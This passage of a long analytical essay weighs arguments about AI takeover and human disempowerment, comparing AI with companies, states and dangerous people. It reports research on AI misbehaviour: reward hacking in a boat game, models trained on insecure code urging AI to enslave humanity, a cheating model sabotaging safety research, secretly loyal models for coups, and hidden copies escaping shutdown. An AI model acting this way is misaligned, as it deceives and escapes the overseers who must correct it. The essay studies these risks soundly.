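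Many people would instead answer that AI could become far more capable than any company. Walmart, the largest private employer in the world, has about 2.1 million staff, or roughly one person in 4,000, and each new employee makes the company harder to coordinate. It has no obvious way of becoming stronger than the rest of humanity. AI developers, however, can keep adding hardware and training better models, and competition gives them a reason to. If one political party wins an election with an AI system that places adverts, the other party needs a better system next time. On this view, developers won't stop at slightly superhuman machines, so it doesn't matter whether such machines could overpower humanity.

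But the argument from ability depends on what rivals a machine would have, because the level of ability it would need rises as theirs does. One modern soldier with a machine gun could have held off a large party of Roman legionaries, but no single soldier can seize a city today because everybody else has better weapons too. People could likewise use some AI systems to watch and restrain others. This would fail if one system got far enough ahead, or if the systems sided with each other against people.

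Coherence is a less promising difference between companies and machines. Yudkowsky observes that companies sometimes act as though they want to survive, and at other times as though their executives can't be bothered. But Grace expects many AI systems to be incoherent too. She describes a range from a simple thermostat to a machine that would buy up research laboratories and build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. Humans aren't very far along that range, and buyers may not want machines that are, for the same reason that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in surprising ways. An incoherent system also wouldn't necessarily become coherent by correcting itself. Grace imagines one that likes apples more than bananas, bananas as much as oranges, oranges more than pears, and pears more than apples. If it notices the problem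 with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences are still circular.

A system like this could run Walmart profitably without ever considering whether to manipulate everybody's brain. That seems plausible for jobs that people already know how to do. It is less plausible for a job that all of humanity has failed at, such as preventing every disease, because the system has to find a method nobody has tried, and many untried methods involve acquiring more resources or deceiving the people who would object.

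### Whether a machine would want so much power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts a part of the usual case that has nothing to do with companies, the instrumental convergence thesis. He thinks its defenders run together three claims:

- Power would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
- A wide range of agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

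The usual case depends on the last claim, but most of the arguments support only the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want a salary, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Similarly, Grace says that taking over the universe would in principle help her find romance, but it would take so much effort that she never considers it. A machine might find it easier, but somebody would have to show that it was easy enough to be worth trying.

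Thorstad argues that misalignment alone doesn't explain why machines would destroy humanity when companies and states have not. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous system would have to care very little about whether humanity was disempowered, or value something else so much that it would disempower humanity anyway. Experimenters have seen training go wrong in smaller ways. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that such agents were very simple, and that language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused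 and gave sensible moral reasons.

That exchange is weak evidence. A confidence trickster understands honesty well, and Thorstad notes that a system planning to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce it. His bank example is more useful, although it can support either side. He leaves the bank alone because of his other values, and a company has such values only because it employs people who hold them. The two sides disagree about whether a machine would have anything that restrained it in the same way. Thorstad has good grounds for saying that nobody has proved a machine would lack such restraints, but his paper offers little evidence that it would have them.

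### Rivals, trade and force

A company that attacked its neighbours would face governments, other companies and an angry public, all about as fast and clever as itself. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales considers whether something similar would hold back a machine that wanted power and cared nothing for people. Such a machine might want to control people for their labour, or to stop them from switching it off. It couldn't do so if it were too weak, and a strong enough machine wouldn't need to, because it would gain little from human labour and have little to fear from human anger. Bales calls the range in between the Goldilocks zone, and isn't sure that it exists.

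Even inside that zone, force might be a bad choice. Wars harm the winner too, and countries often find it cheaper to buy what their neighbours make than to seize it. People under attack would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled, and might find allies among rival machines. Bales cites research which found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many partners can make it more likely, because each country then depends less on any one of the others. He infers that trade might keep the peace best in a world with just one advanced AI system. Many rival machines might keep one another in check, as some hope, but trading with one another would make them less dependent on people.

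A machine that didn't need people would have no reason to rule them. It would also have one less reason not to harm them, for example by taking the land and energy they live on. Bales's argument and Yudkowsky's remark about paperclips both rely on the idea that being needed protects people. Companies and states both need people, but states have a much worse record of harming them.

### The record of states

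Grace's comparison is too favourable to organisations because it leaves out the most powerful ones, governments, which have the largest budgets and nearly all the heavy weapons. Companies behave better partly because governments make them. For example, no government would let a company keep nuclear missiles of its own.

Companies have behaved more like states when nobody stopped them. The English East India Company conquered much of India, and had an army of roughly 200,000 men by the early nineteenth century, according to William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019).

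In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, not including deaths in battle. He attributed about 62 million to the Soviet Union, 35 million to communist China and 21 million to Nazi Germany. Other scholars consider some of these figures much too high. The historian Timothy Snyder, writing in 2011 with the benefit of the Soviet archives, estimated that Stalin's government deliberately killed about 6 million civilians and Hitler's about 11 million. Even these lower estimates total about 17 million people killed by two governments in little more than two decades.

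None of this threatened the whole species, but nuclear weapons might. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world's governments had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and still have about 12,000. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022, *Nature Food*) estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine, as soot blocked sunlight and harvests failed. Two rival states have had such weapons since 1949 without fighting that war, and people often take this as a sign that states can manage extreme risks.

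It is a weak sign, as a short calculation shows. If the chance of nuclear war is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of getting through 77 of them is

P(no war in 77 years) = (1 − p)^77.

If p is 1%, the chance of a clean record is 46%. It falls to 5% only when p reaches 3.8%. We therefore can't rule out a risk of 1% or 2% a year from the record alone, and a risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century. Moreover, if a war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to examine the record, so anyone who examines it will find that their own species has survived.

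Grace's rewritten argument therefore no longer leads to an obviously false conclusion when applied to states, since many sensible people think governments might destroy civilisation. But no government has ruled the whole world or lasted forever, even though several had rulers who wanted both, so something has held them back.

### Why rulers need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely because they can't function without them. It draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, and on the political scientist Margaret Levi, who showed how much even tax collection depends on willing compliance. Even a totalitarian state, which can ignore voters, needs people to staff its secret police. Modern economies also need educated workers,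 so governments built schools. In South Korea and Taiwan, investment in education helped turn dictatorships into democracies within about two generations.

The people who work for companies and states can refuse, leak or leave. In August 1991, a group of Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but the commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. The coup collapsed within three days. Much of the East India Company's Bengal army mutinied in 1857, and the British government took over the company's territories the following year. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, used his own judgment to decide that it was a false alarm and told his superiors so.

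Suppose, with invented figures, that a plot needs the help of N people, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that they all go along is 0.99^N, which is 90% for ten people, 37% for a hundred and about 0.004% for a thousand.

Real people don't decide independently. A soldier who sees his comrades obey is more likely to obey, and rulers choose loyal units. A plot can also usually survive a few refusals. Governments have therefore carried out crimes that needed many thousands of helpers far more often than the formula suggests, as Rummel's and Snyder's figures show. Many of the victims were people the rulers considered enemies or thought they could do without. Rulers' dependence on people protects those whose cooperation they need, and protects others only as far as the helpers care about them. It has limited rulers' control more effectively than it has protected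 minorities.

### Which of these restraints would bind a machine

Today's AI systems depend on people even more than dictators do. People mine the metals, make the chips, run the power stations and replace the parts that break. A machine that killed its maintenance staff would soon stop working. This restraint is strong and will last until robots can do the same jobs. Anyone who expects a takeover therefore has to explain how the machine would keep running until then.

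But there may be nobody to refuse within the machine's own operations. If the plot above used a thousand copies of one model instead of a thousand people, the copies would tend to make the same decision. If they always did, the chance that all of them went along would be 99%, the same as for a single accomplice. This similarity could also help, because if developers could train one model to refuse reliably, all thousand copies would refuse.

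| Restraint | On a company or state | On a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers refuse or leak | Strong when a plan needs many people | Strong while it needs people, and afterwards only as good as its own willingness to refuse |
| Rivals | Usually about as strong as itself | Depends on its lead, and on whose side the other machines take |
| Punishment | Falls on executives and rulers personally | Shutdown or retraining, which a hidden copy might escape |
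| Death | Removes every ruler in the end | No natural lifespan |

Punishment deserves a closer look, because a machine that wants to keep running is, in principle, a machine that people can threaten. Suppose an agent gains G if its plot succeeds and loses L if it fails, and the chance of failure is q. The plot is worth attempting only if

(1 − q) × G > q × L.

Suppose a general would gain 10 if a plot succeeded and lose 100 if it failed, because he would be shot. The plot is worth attempting only if the chance of failure is below about 9%. An AI system that would also gain 10, but is about to be replaced by a newer model, has perhaps 1 left to lose, so the plot is worth attempting even if the chance of failure is 90%. Nuclear deterrence also depends on how much each side has to lose, since the leaders have cities, families and their own lives at stake. It would work poorly against an agent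 that cared about none of these.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that the law let AI systems own property and make contracts, so that they have something to lose and a reason to trade. This would apply Bales's point about trade through law. Whether it would work depends on whether property can buy anything that serves the systems' goals.

Lawyers face the more basic problem of identifying the culprit. A person who commits fraud can still be identified at trial, but an AI agent may have been copied many times or deleted by then. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes attaching liability to "A-corps", companies that AI agents operate and humans own, so that a victim has a definite defendant with assets. One objection is that this would help AI systems take over the economy. The paper replies that the profits from automation have to go somewhere,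 and that human owners will be disinclined to let an AI use company assets for its own purposes. That reply works for owners who pay attention, but owners who can't follow what their company does can't object to it. The paper leaves the wider loss of human influence to be addressed through politics.

### States that no longer need their citizens

Being indispensable also protects people from human institutions, and AI could remove that protection without any machine rebelling. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep institutions roughly in line with what they want. People exert explicit control when they vote, strike or boycott a shop, and implicit control because institutions need their work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Institutions in such an economy can't ignore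 people for long, because people do most of the buying and most of the work.

Suppose AI systems do exactly what their owners ask, and become better and cheaper than people at nearly every job. Firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't, and governments that insist on human officials and soldiers fall behind governments that automate. Most income no longer goes to workers. The state relies on taxes from AI profits, so it has less to gain from educating its citizens. Automated surveillance and weapons replace police and soldiers who might have refused an order, and officials rely on AI systems to draft and interpret laws that few people can understand. Kulveit and colleagues think people might at first grow richer while losing influence, but later be unable to afford land or energy because machines could put both to more profitable use.

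Oil states are the nearest existing example. Rulers who can fund their governments with oil depend less on an educated, productive population, so they have less reason to provide schools or freedoms. Rulers who could fund their governments with AI might come to resemble them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises this argument by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who call the danger the "intelligence curse" after the resource curse. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) draws the same parallel and recommends taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so.

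It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both have spent oil money on public jobs, subsidies and services. But Saudis have no vote on who governs them. The oil states are therefore better evidence that people could lose political influence than that they would lose their livelihoods. Norway was already a settled democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and its people have kept both, so the institutions a country has before the money arrives seem to matter a good deal.

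One objection is that institutions check each other. If the economy stops serving people, the state can tax the machines' owners and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this only moves the problem to the state, because citizens would rely on it for their living while it no longer needed their taxes. Institutions can also undermine each other, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and public attitudes.

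This answer may underrate voting. Pensioners do little paid work and no fighting, but politicians in most democracies court them because they turn out to vote. However, pensioners also have working relatives, and the soldiers and officials who would have to enforce a pension cut expect to draw pensions themselves. There has never been a country where none of the voters were needed for anything else, so nobody knows how much influence voting would give them.

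The scenario also assumes that AI will replace workers instead of taking over some of their tasks. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, identifies this as one of the main points of dispute. People who expect AI to take over only some tasks argue that complex work will still need human review, that ageing societies are short of workers, and that growth will create new occupations. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines did narrow jobs and left the judgement to people. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody has to know which sum to do, and AI systems increasingly handle both. They also present a simple model in which wages rise through the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before machines can do everything. If the model is roughly right, workers can infer very little about their future position from good wages today. The dispute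 matters less for power than for wages, because a few thousand people in jobs that no machine could do would have a great deal of leverage, and everybody else might have none.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption while human influence declines. Progress in AI needs chip factories, electricity, investors and customers, and a society in serious trouble might fail to supply them. Human influence might then stop declining before it was lost completely.

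Whether people could recover is a separate question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that depending on AI is not the same as being disempowered by it, and that disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that disempowerment would be permanent, mainly because losses of influence over the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another, so people can't rely on one of the three to win back the others. They add that automated surveillance and policing could put an end to revolution, which has always been the last resort. Permanence is the hardest part of their case to establish. The argument about revolution, for instance, holds only if the machines keep obeying the state, or at least keep suppressing its opponents, for as long as anyone might want to resist.

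### Coups with few accomplices

A would-be dictator need not wait for this to happen gradually. Seizing a country has always required the cooperation of many people, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that sufficiently capable AI could replace them. They worry that heads of state or company bosses could replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. They also worry that an insider at an AI company might train a model to be secretly loyal to him, and that the model might pass this loyalty on to successors it helped build. Finally, a small group might have exclusive access to the best systems for planning, cyberattacks and weapons design.

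This lowers N in the earlier calculation. If a coup that once needed a thousand accomplices needs ten, the chance that nobody refuses rises from 0.004% to 90%, even if the plotters are no cleverer or crueller than those of 1991. Needing fewer accomplices would have the same effect whether a general, a chief executive or a machine was trying to take power.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditors to search models for hidden loyalties, and several independent bodies to have access to the most capable systems. These measures would restore some of the refusals lost to automation. They are only as reliable as the training and the audits, and a head of state who controlled the auditors could evade them.

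Such a coup may be harder than it sounds. Software can't guard a television station, so the plotters will still need soldiers until there are enough drones and robots. Their opponents will also have AI systems, unless one group is far ahead. Foreign governments may also object to a neighbour with a fully automated army.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thinks that anyone who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. The plotter would have to trust the machines completely, and could not easily use people to monitor them. In the commenter's view, it would be surprisingly good news about alignment if the systems took over a country on his instructions and then handed him the power. The commenter offers no data, but the mutiny of 1857 shows why a second source of force matters. When the Bengal army rose, the East India Company still had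 its Madras and Bombay armies, which stayed largely loyal, and British troops helped to put the rising down. A plotter who had replaced his soldiers with AI systems might have nobody else to call on.

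## How wide is the range of human behaviour, and would machines fall outside it?

An officer facing a mutiny can guess that his soldiers want better pay, less danger or a different government, because he is a person too. He would find it harder to guess what mutinous machines wanted. Some writers think such a guess would be almost worthless, because people are nearly identical compared with all the minds that engineers might build. But human behaviour already ranges from that of Francis of Assisi to that of Heinrich Himmler, so it isn't obvious that machines would fall outside that range.

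### The space of possible minds

In 1984 the computer scientist Aaron Sloman proposed that researchers map what he called the space of possible minds, as Ball (2022) recounts in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman expected many divisions in this space, rather than one boundary between things with minds and things without, and wanted researchers to describe each mind by what it can and can't do. He expected variety among machines too, since two identical computers can behave very differently if they run different programs. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes in the space extraterrestrials, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats all minds as software and concludes that there are infinitely many.

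*The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is the most familiar source of the claim that humans occupy a very small part of this space. Yudkowsky draws all of humanity as a tiny dot on a map of possible minds, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ too much. A child's genes come from two parents, so the complicated parts of the brain have to be much the same in everybody or they wouldn't fit together. Engineers don't have this constraint, so Yudkowsky thinks that "AI" is about as informative a category as "everything that isn't a duck", and that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

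People rely on this similarity whenever they deal with strangers. As LessWrong's *Mind design space* notes, we can safely assume that a random human feels anger and sadness, can see and hear, and speaks a language. We couldn't assume any of this about a mind picked at random from all possible minds.

Yudkowsky supports the point by counting the minds that a trillion bits can specify. There are about 2^1,000,000,000,000 of them, and each is a chance for a claim about all minds to be false, or for a claim about at least one mind to be true. This is a good answer to anyone who insists that no machine could want to harm people, but we can't use it to estimate how likely such a machine is, because nobody picks designs at random. When MinibearRex (2012) reposted the essay for discussion, one commenter asked about the much smaller set of AIs that people could invent in the near future.

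Phil Goetz, a reader, agreed that the space is very large but raised another objection. Yudkowsky had mentioned ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that people share with plants and bacteria, to show how alike living things are. Goetz replied that every English document contains the word "the", but this doesn't make *Hamlet* more like an English restaurant menu than like a foreign play. If sharing parts doesn't make two things similar overall, a machine built from completely different parts might still resemble a person in what it wants.

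### Clever people with every kind of goal

Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, uses the variety among humans to defend Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on its goals. Among scientists, Darwin was humanitarian, Newton was vindictive, and Shirō Ishii, an army microbiologist, ran the Japanese unit that killed prisoners in biological-weapons experiments. He also cites politicians. The psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave intelligence tests to the leading Nazis on trial at Nuremberg, and the scores in his *Nuremberg Diary* (1947) average about 128, compared with 100 for the general population.

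A few clever villains show that intelligence doesn't guarantee decency, but not that the two are unrelated. Travis Hirschi and Michael Hindelang concluded in *Intelligence and Delinquency* (1977) that delinquents score somewhat lower on intelligence tests than other young people, although the police may also catch fewer of the clever ones. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with such a tendency because it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are common.

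Armstrong then argues that if people can build a human-level AI, they can build one with any goal that some human has had. This is clearest for a brain emulation, which would copy the person's goals along with everything else. Since humans have included saints, serial killers and crowds who enjoyed public executions, the range of possible machine goals is already very wide.

He thinks engineers could then push it further by rewarding a copy of a saint for ever more saintly behaviour, or by taking a charity worker obsessed with saving people she never meets and replacing "saving lives" with "making paperclips". He admits this is speculative, and it is the weakest part of the argument, because a person's concern for others may be tied up with everything else she knows and does. His other method relies on how people already respond to threats and pay. Someone with a gun to his head will do almost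 anything without becoming less intelligent, and some people have organised the logistics of genocides for a salary. An AI could similarly combine a clever part that wants to survive with a simple part that threatens it.

For superhuman machines, Armstrong imagines an oracle, an AI that does nothing but answer questions accurately. A human-level AI with any goal could ask the oracle which action would best achieve that goal, and then take it. Together they would form a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who denies the thesis has to explain why nobody could build the oracle, or why nobody could use it this way.

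Some philosophers expect sufficiently rational agents to converge on the same morality. Armstrong replies that designers with immoral goals would try to prevent this, so the convergence would have to happen despite their efforts every time. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The question is persuasive about narrow programs but less so about a machine that has read all of moral philosophy, though many people have read moral philosophy and still behaved badly.

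The makers of real machines will aim for a small part of the space of possible goals, and Armstrong doesn't claim that the machines' goals will be arbitrary. He offers the thesis mainly as a warning that makers can't rely on a machine's intelligence to give it the goals they want.

### How common are dangerous people?

Psychologists have studied psychopathy more than most other dangerous traits. It is a personality disorder marked by a lack of remorse and by behaviour that breaks moral or legal rules. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 15 studies covering 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics, and estimated that 4.5% were psychopaths. The figure was only 1.2% with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, the most respected instrument.

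The checklist has 20 items. An assessor interviews the person, reads their files and gives each item 0, 1 or 2 points. A total of 30 or more usually counts as psychopathy. Robert Hare developed the checklist by studying prisoners, so it includes items such as juvenile delinquency and revoked parole. A callous person who has never been in trouble with the law will score low on these.

Other studies use questionnaires, and some set their cut-offs relative to the average score. One Belgian study counted anyone scoring above 70 on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of the reference population will score above 70, however kind or cruel that population is. An Australian study of purchasing staff set its cut-off at 65 on another questionnaire, which would include about 6.7%. Much of the difference between published rates may therefore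 come from the researchers' choice of cut-off.

The following year, the Spanish team tried several definitions of psychopathy on the same people in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022). One definition required most of the relevant traits to be at least one standard deviation from average, which gave a rate of around 0.55%, or 1.65% for a milder form. Students recruited their own relatives and friends, so the sample of 682 may leave out people whom no student wanted to invite. The earlier review had found rates of 7.9% among men and 2.9% among women. This study found no significant difference between the sexes, but it was unlikely to detect one, since 0.55% of the sample is only about four people.

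If these rates applied to the world's nearly 6 billion adults, between about 30 million and 260 million of them would be psychopaths. Most psychopaths never kill anybody. Sanz-García and colleagues also report growing evidence that psychopathy differs from ordinary personality only in degree. If that is right, even very dangerous people are at the far end of scales that include everyone.

Skvarc et al. (2026) describe research on benevolent traits, such as faith in humanity, as comparatively limited. One exception, *Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists* (Marsh et al., 2014), studied people who had given a kidney to a stranger. Their brains responded more strongly than other people's to frightened faces, whereas psychopaths' brains tend to respond less strongly. The sample was small, but the results suggest that extreme altruists and psychopaths fall on the same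 scale.

### Malevolent leaders

A psychopath with an ordinary job can hurt only a limited number of people. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, worry about people who combine great power with some of four dark traits: manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They cite evidence that Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture, and that Mao enjoyed watching it. Hitler had the hanging of the 1944 plotters filmed and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film repeatedly.

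Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that this doesn't prove that the leaders' personalities caused the atrocities. Extremist ideologies and political instability may matter more. Historians may also look harder for cruelty in rulers who did great harm. But Althaus and Baumann also point to autocrats such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain, who had considerable power and used it much better. The difference suggests that character matters when few institutions restrain a leader, although these men also ruled in very different circumstances.

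The most dangerous people may be missing from the statistics. Someone who is malevolent and self-controlled has no reason to see a therapist and takes care not to be convicted. Many dictators presented themselves as selfless servants of the people. Althaus and Baumann therefore want tests that a clever liar can't cheat, which developers also need when they examine an AI system for hidden goals.

*What is malevolence?*, a later post, defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being, or to fail to value it. A machine that used people as raw material for paperclips would meet the second half of this definition without hating anyone. Humans rarely lack all concern for everyone. Even tyrants usually want admirers, which gives them a reason to keep some people alive that a machine might not have.

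### Decent people with far more power

Even people with no dark traits might be dangerous if they became powerful enough. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) calls this the human non-alignment argument. People who broadly agree about what would be good in the present world might choose very different futures if they had far more power. AI may give some people that power, and the result might be catastrophic by most other people's values, even if the AI did exactly what its owners asked.

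Grace and Young give the example of a utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian who might agree on policies today, such as cleaning up rivers. With unlimited power, though, the utilitarian might cover the planet with computers running blissful minds, and the ecologist might remove nearly all the people to make room for wild nature. The Christian would probably regard either outcome as a disaster.

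Small disagreements don't automatically lead to disaster. Suppose two people's ratings of possible futures have a correlation of 0.9, and both sets of ratings follow a bell curve. If one of them picks his favourite from a million futures, it will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average by his standards and about 0.9 × 4.9 = 4.4 by the other person's. She would have preferred a different future, but she still does extremely well. The argument therefore works only if people's values diverge on extreme options, even though they agree about ordinary ones.

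In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, compares human values with machine-learning systems, which often fail on inputs unlike their training data. Human moral intuitions also developed in a narrow range of conditions. If AI gave people great power very quickly, their values might no longer apply, or might give essentially random answers. An AI that searched for whatever people like most might also discover the equivalent of an optical illusion, something people find irresistible but that does them no good. No one has ever controlled all of humanity, so there is no direct evidence about how an ordinary, decent person would behave in that position.

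Grace and Young list two replies. The first is that human values might turn out to be reasonably similar, possibly after a great deal of reflection. The second is that the argument also applies to anything that gives people more power, so it doesn't show that AI is unusually dangerous among technologies people want. The second reply is right that the argument applies this broadly, but schools and vaccines make many people slightly more powerful, and those people still have to bargain with one another. A technology that let a few people choose the future alone would be much worse. On this argument, the danger depends on how much power people gain and how widely they share it, and it can exist even if the machine has no goals of its own.

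### What AI systems learn from people

Today's most widely used AI systems are language models, which are not drawn at random from the space of possible minds. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. To predict what a doctor, a swindler or a character in a novel would write next, the model has to learn how such people behave. Further training then makes it respond as a helpful assistant. The system's parts are very different from neurons, but its behaviour starts out close to that of humans, as Goetz's objection would allow.

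Experiments on narrow training suggest how strong this pull is. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, and about 20% of its answers to a selected set were malicious. Some recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others named prominent Nazis as ideal dinner guests. A version of the paper in *Nature* (2026) reported such answers up to half the time for some models.

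The same insecure code didn't make the model malicious when the user in the training examples asked for it for a computer security class. The model that did become malicious had apparently picked up on what sort of assistant would write such code without being asked. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, gives further support for this explanation. The team found a pattern of activity inside the altered models that they could adjust to increase or reduce the malicious behaviour. In ordinary text, the same pattern was strongest in quotations from morally dubious characters. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to make the model behave normally again.

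Training can draw a model towards a very specific known character. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model on 90 facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each fact was harmless on its own, and none identified him. The model began to answer as Hitler and also gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

These results resemble Althaus and Baumann's observation that the dark traits tend to occur together in people, which has led some psychologists to propose a general factor of malevolence. If people who secretly sabotage their customers are also more likely to be cruel in other ways, their writing will reflect this, and a model can learn the connection.

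The resemblance is incomplete, however. A person who wanted to enslave humanity would presumably still want to from one question to the next, whereas the altered GPT-4o gave acceptable answers about 80% of the time. Some of its malicious behaviour also came from stories about evil machines. Training on human text can therefore give a model motives that people have imagined but never had.

### Motives with no close human counterpart

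Systems that learn from a score instead of human text behave less like people. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for finishing. The program found a lagoon where it could drive in circles, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players. People also exploit badly designed rules, but usually for money or to win, while this program had no goal beyond the points.

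Language models can also acquire humanlike preferences in ways that people can't. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although no list mentioned an owl. The effect largely vanished when the two models were built from different base models. The researchers passed on malicious tendencies by the same method, so a developer who read every training example might still miss them.

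Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 (2025) reports that when two copies of the model talked to each other with no set task, nearly all the conversations turned to consciousness. They commonly ended in expressions of gratitude and cosmic unity, or in near silence. Even in tests where one copy had a task, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of the conversations went this way within 50 turns. Anthropic had not deliberately trained the model to do this. The themes come from human spiritual writing, but two people picked at random wouldn't drift into them nearly every time.

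None of these systems had a goal as harmful and alien as the paperclip maximiser's. The boat program was simple, and a repeated drift in conversation may not be a motive at all. But these cases weaken the hope that learning from people will keep machines within the human range. Developers also increasingly train language models by trial and error on automatically scored tasks, as the boat's designers did, and this could pull the models further from human patterns. So far, it has sometimes pulled them towards human patterns instead. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025) that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research. Learning to cheat had made the model act more like a dishonest person in general. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting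 removed the implication that it was dishonest, and prevented most of the wider misbehaviour.

### Average, spread and familiarity

Whether machines are more dangerous than people depends partly on how the average machine behaves, which experimenters can test by exposing machines and people to the same temptation. It also depends on how much individuals differ and how well observers know the range of behaviour.

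Suppose, with invented figures, that ill will follows a bell curve and that anyone more than three standard deviations above average is dangerous. Among a million people, about 1,350 would be dangerous, and the number would almost always be between 1,200 and 1,500. A society can prepare for that by deciding how many police officers to employ and making sure that no single clerk can empty the treasury.

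A million copies of one AI model would all have nearly the same level of ill will. Suppose nobody knows what that level is, and observers' uncertainty about it follows the same bell curve. The expected number of dangerous copies is again 1,350, so comparing averages would show no difference between the two populations. In practice, though, either none of the copies or all million will be dangerous, and the chance that all of them are is about one in 740. Police officers and careful clerks would be little use against dangerous copies, because their own AI assistants would be dangerous too.

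The example exaggerates how alike copies are. Betley's altered model gave different answers to the same question, and instructions can make two copies behave very differently. A world with many competing models would also have more variety. But the example still shows why a wide range of behaviour can be safer than a narrow one when we don't know where the narrow one lies.

People have been observing one another for thousands of years, and the human brain has changed little in that time, so we can still learn something about a modern dictator from evidence about a Roman emperor. Developers replace AI models within months, so a finding about GPT-4o may not hold for its successor. But researchers can study a model in ways that no psychologist could have studied Stalin. They can run the same model a million times, alter its training and look inside it, as Wang's team did.

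The human record covers only people who grew old, had rivals, and could not think much faster than those around them. If someone escaped those limits, Wei Dai's doubts about human values would apply to them, and the record would be a much less reliable guide to what they might do.

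## Do people and AI systems behave differently under the same temptation?

Suppose a shop leaves a new cashier alone with an open till and gives an AI agent control of its bank account, and only the agent steals. This wouldn't show that machines are less honest than people, because the two may have faced different temptations. The cashier could have spent the money but may have suspected a hidden camera, and the agent may have had no use for the money.

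A fair comparison would give a person and a machine the same task, information and stakes. Both would also have to believe the situation was real, or at least doubt it equally. The stakes are the hardest to match, because nobody knows what, if anything, a language model stands to gain.

Percentages also mean different things for people and models. Researchers usually test many people a few times each, but run one model a hundred times. If 40% of people cheat, most of the others may be people who would never cheat, and an employer can try to hire them. But when one model cheats in 40% of its runs, every copy has about the same chance of cheating, so choosing a different copy doesn't help.

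### Cheating for somebody else

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) makes the closest direct comparison so far. In its game, a player sees ten die rolls, reports them, and earns one cent for every spot reported. The rolls were 6, 6, 3, 1, 4, 5, 3, 3, 1 and 3, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60.

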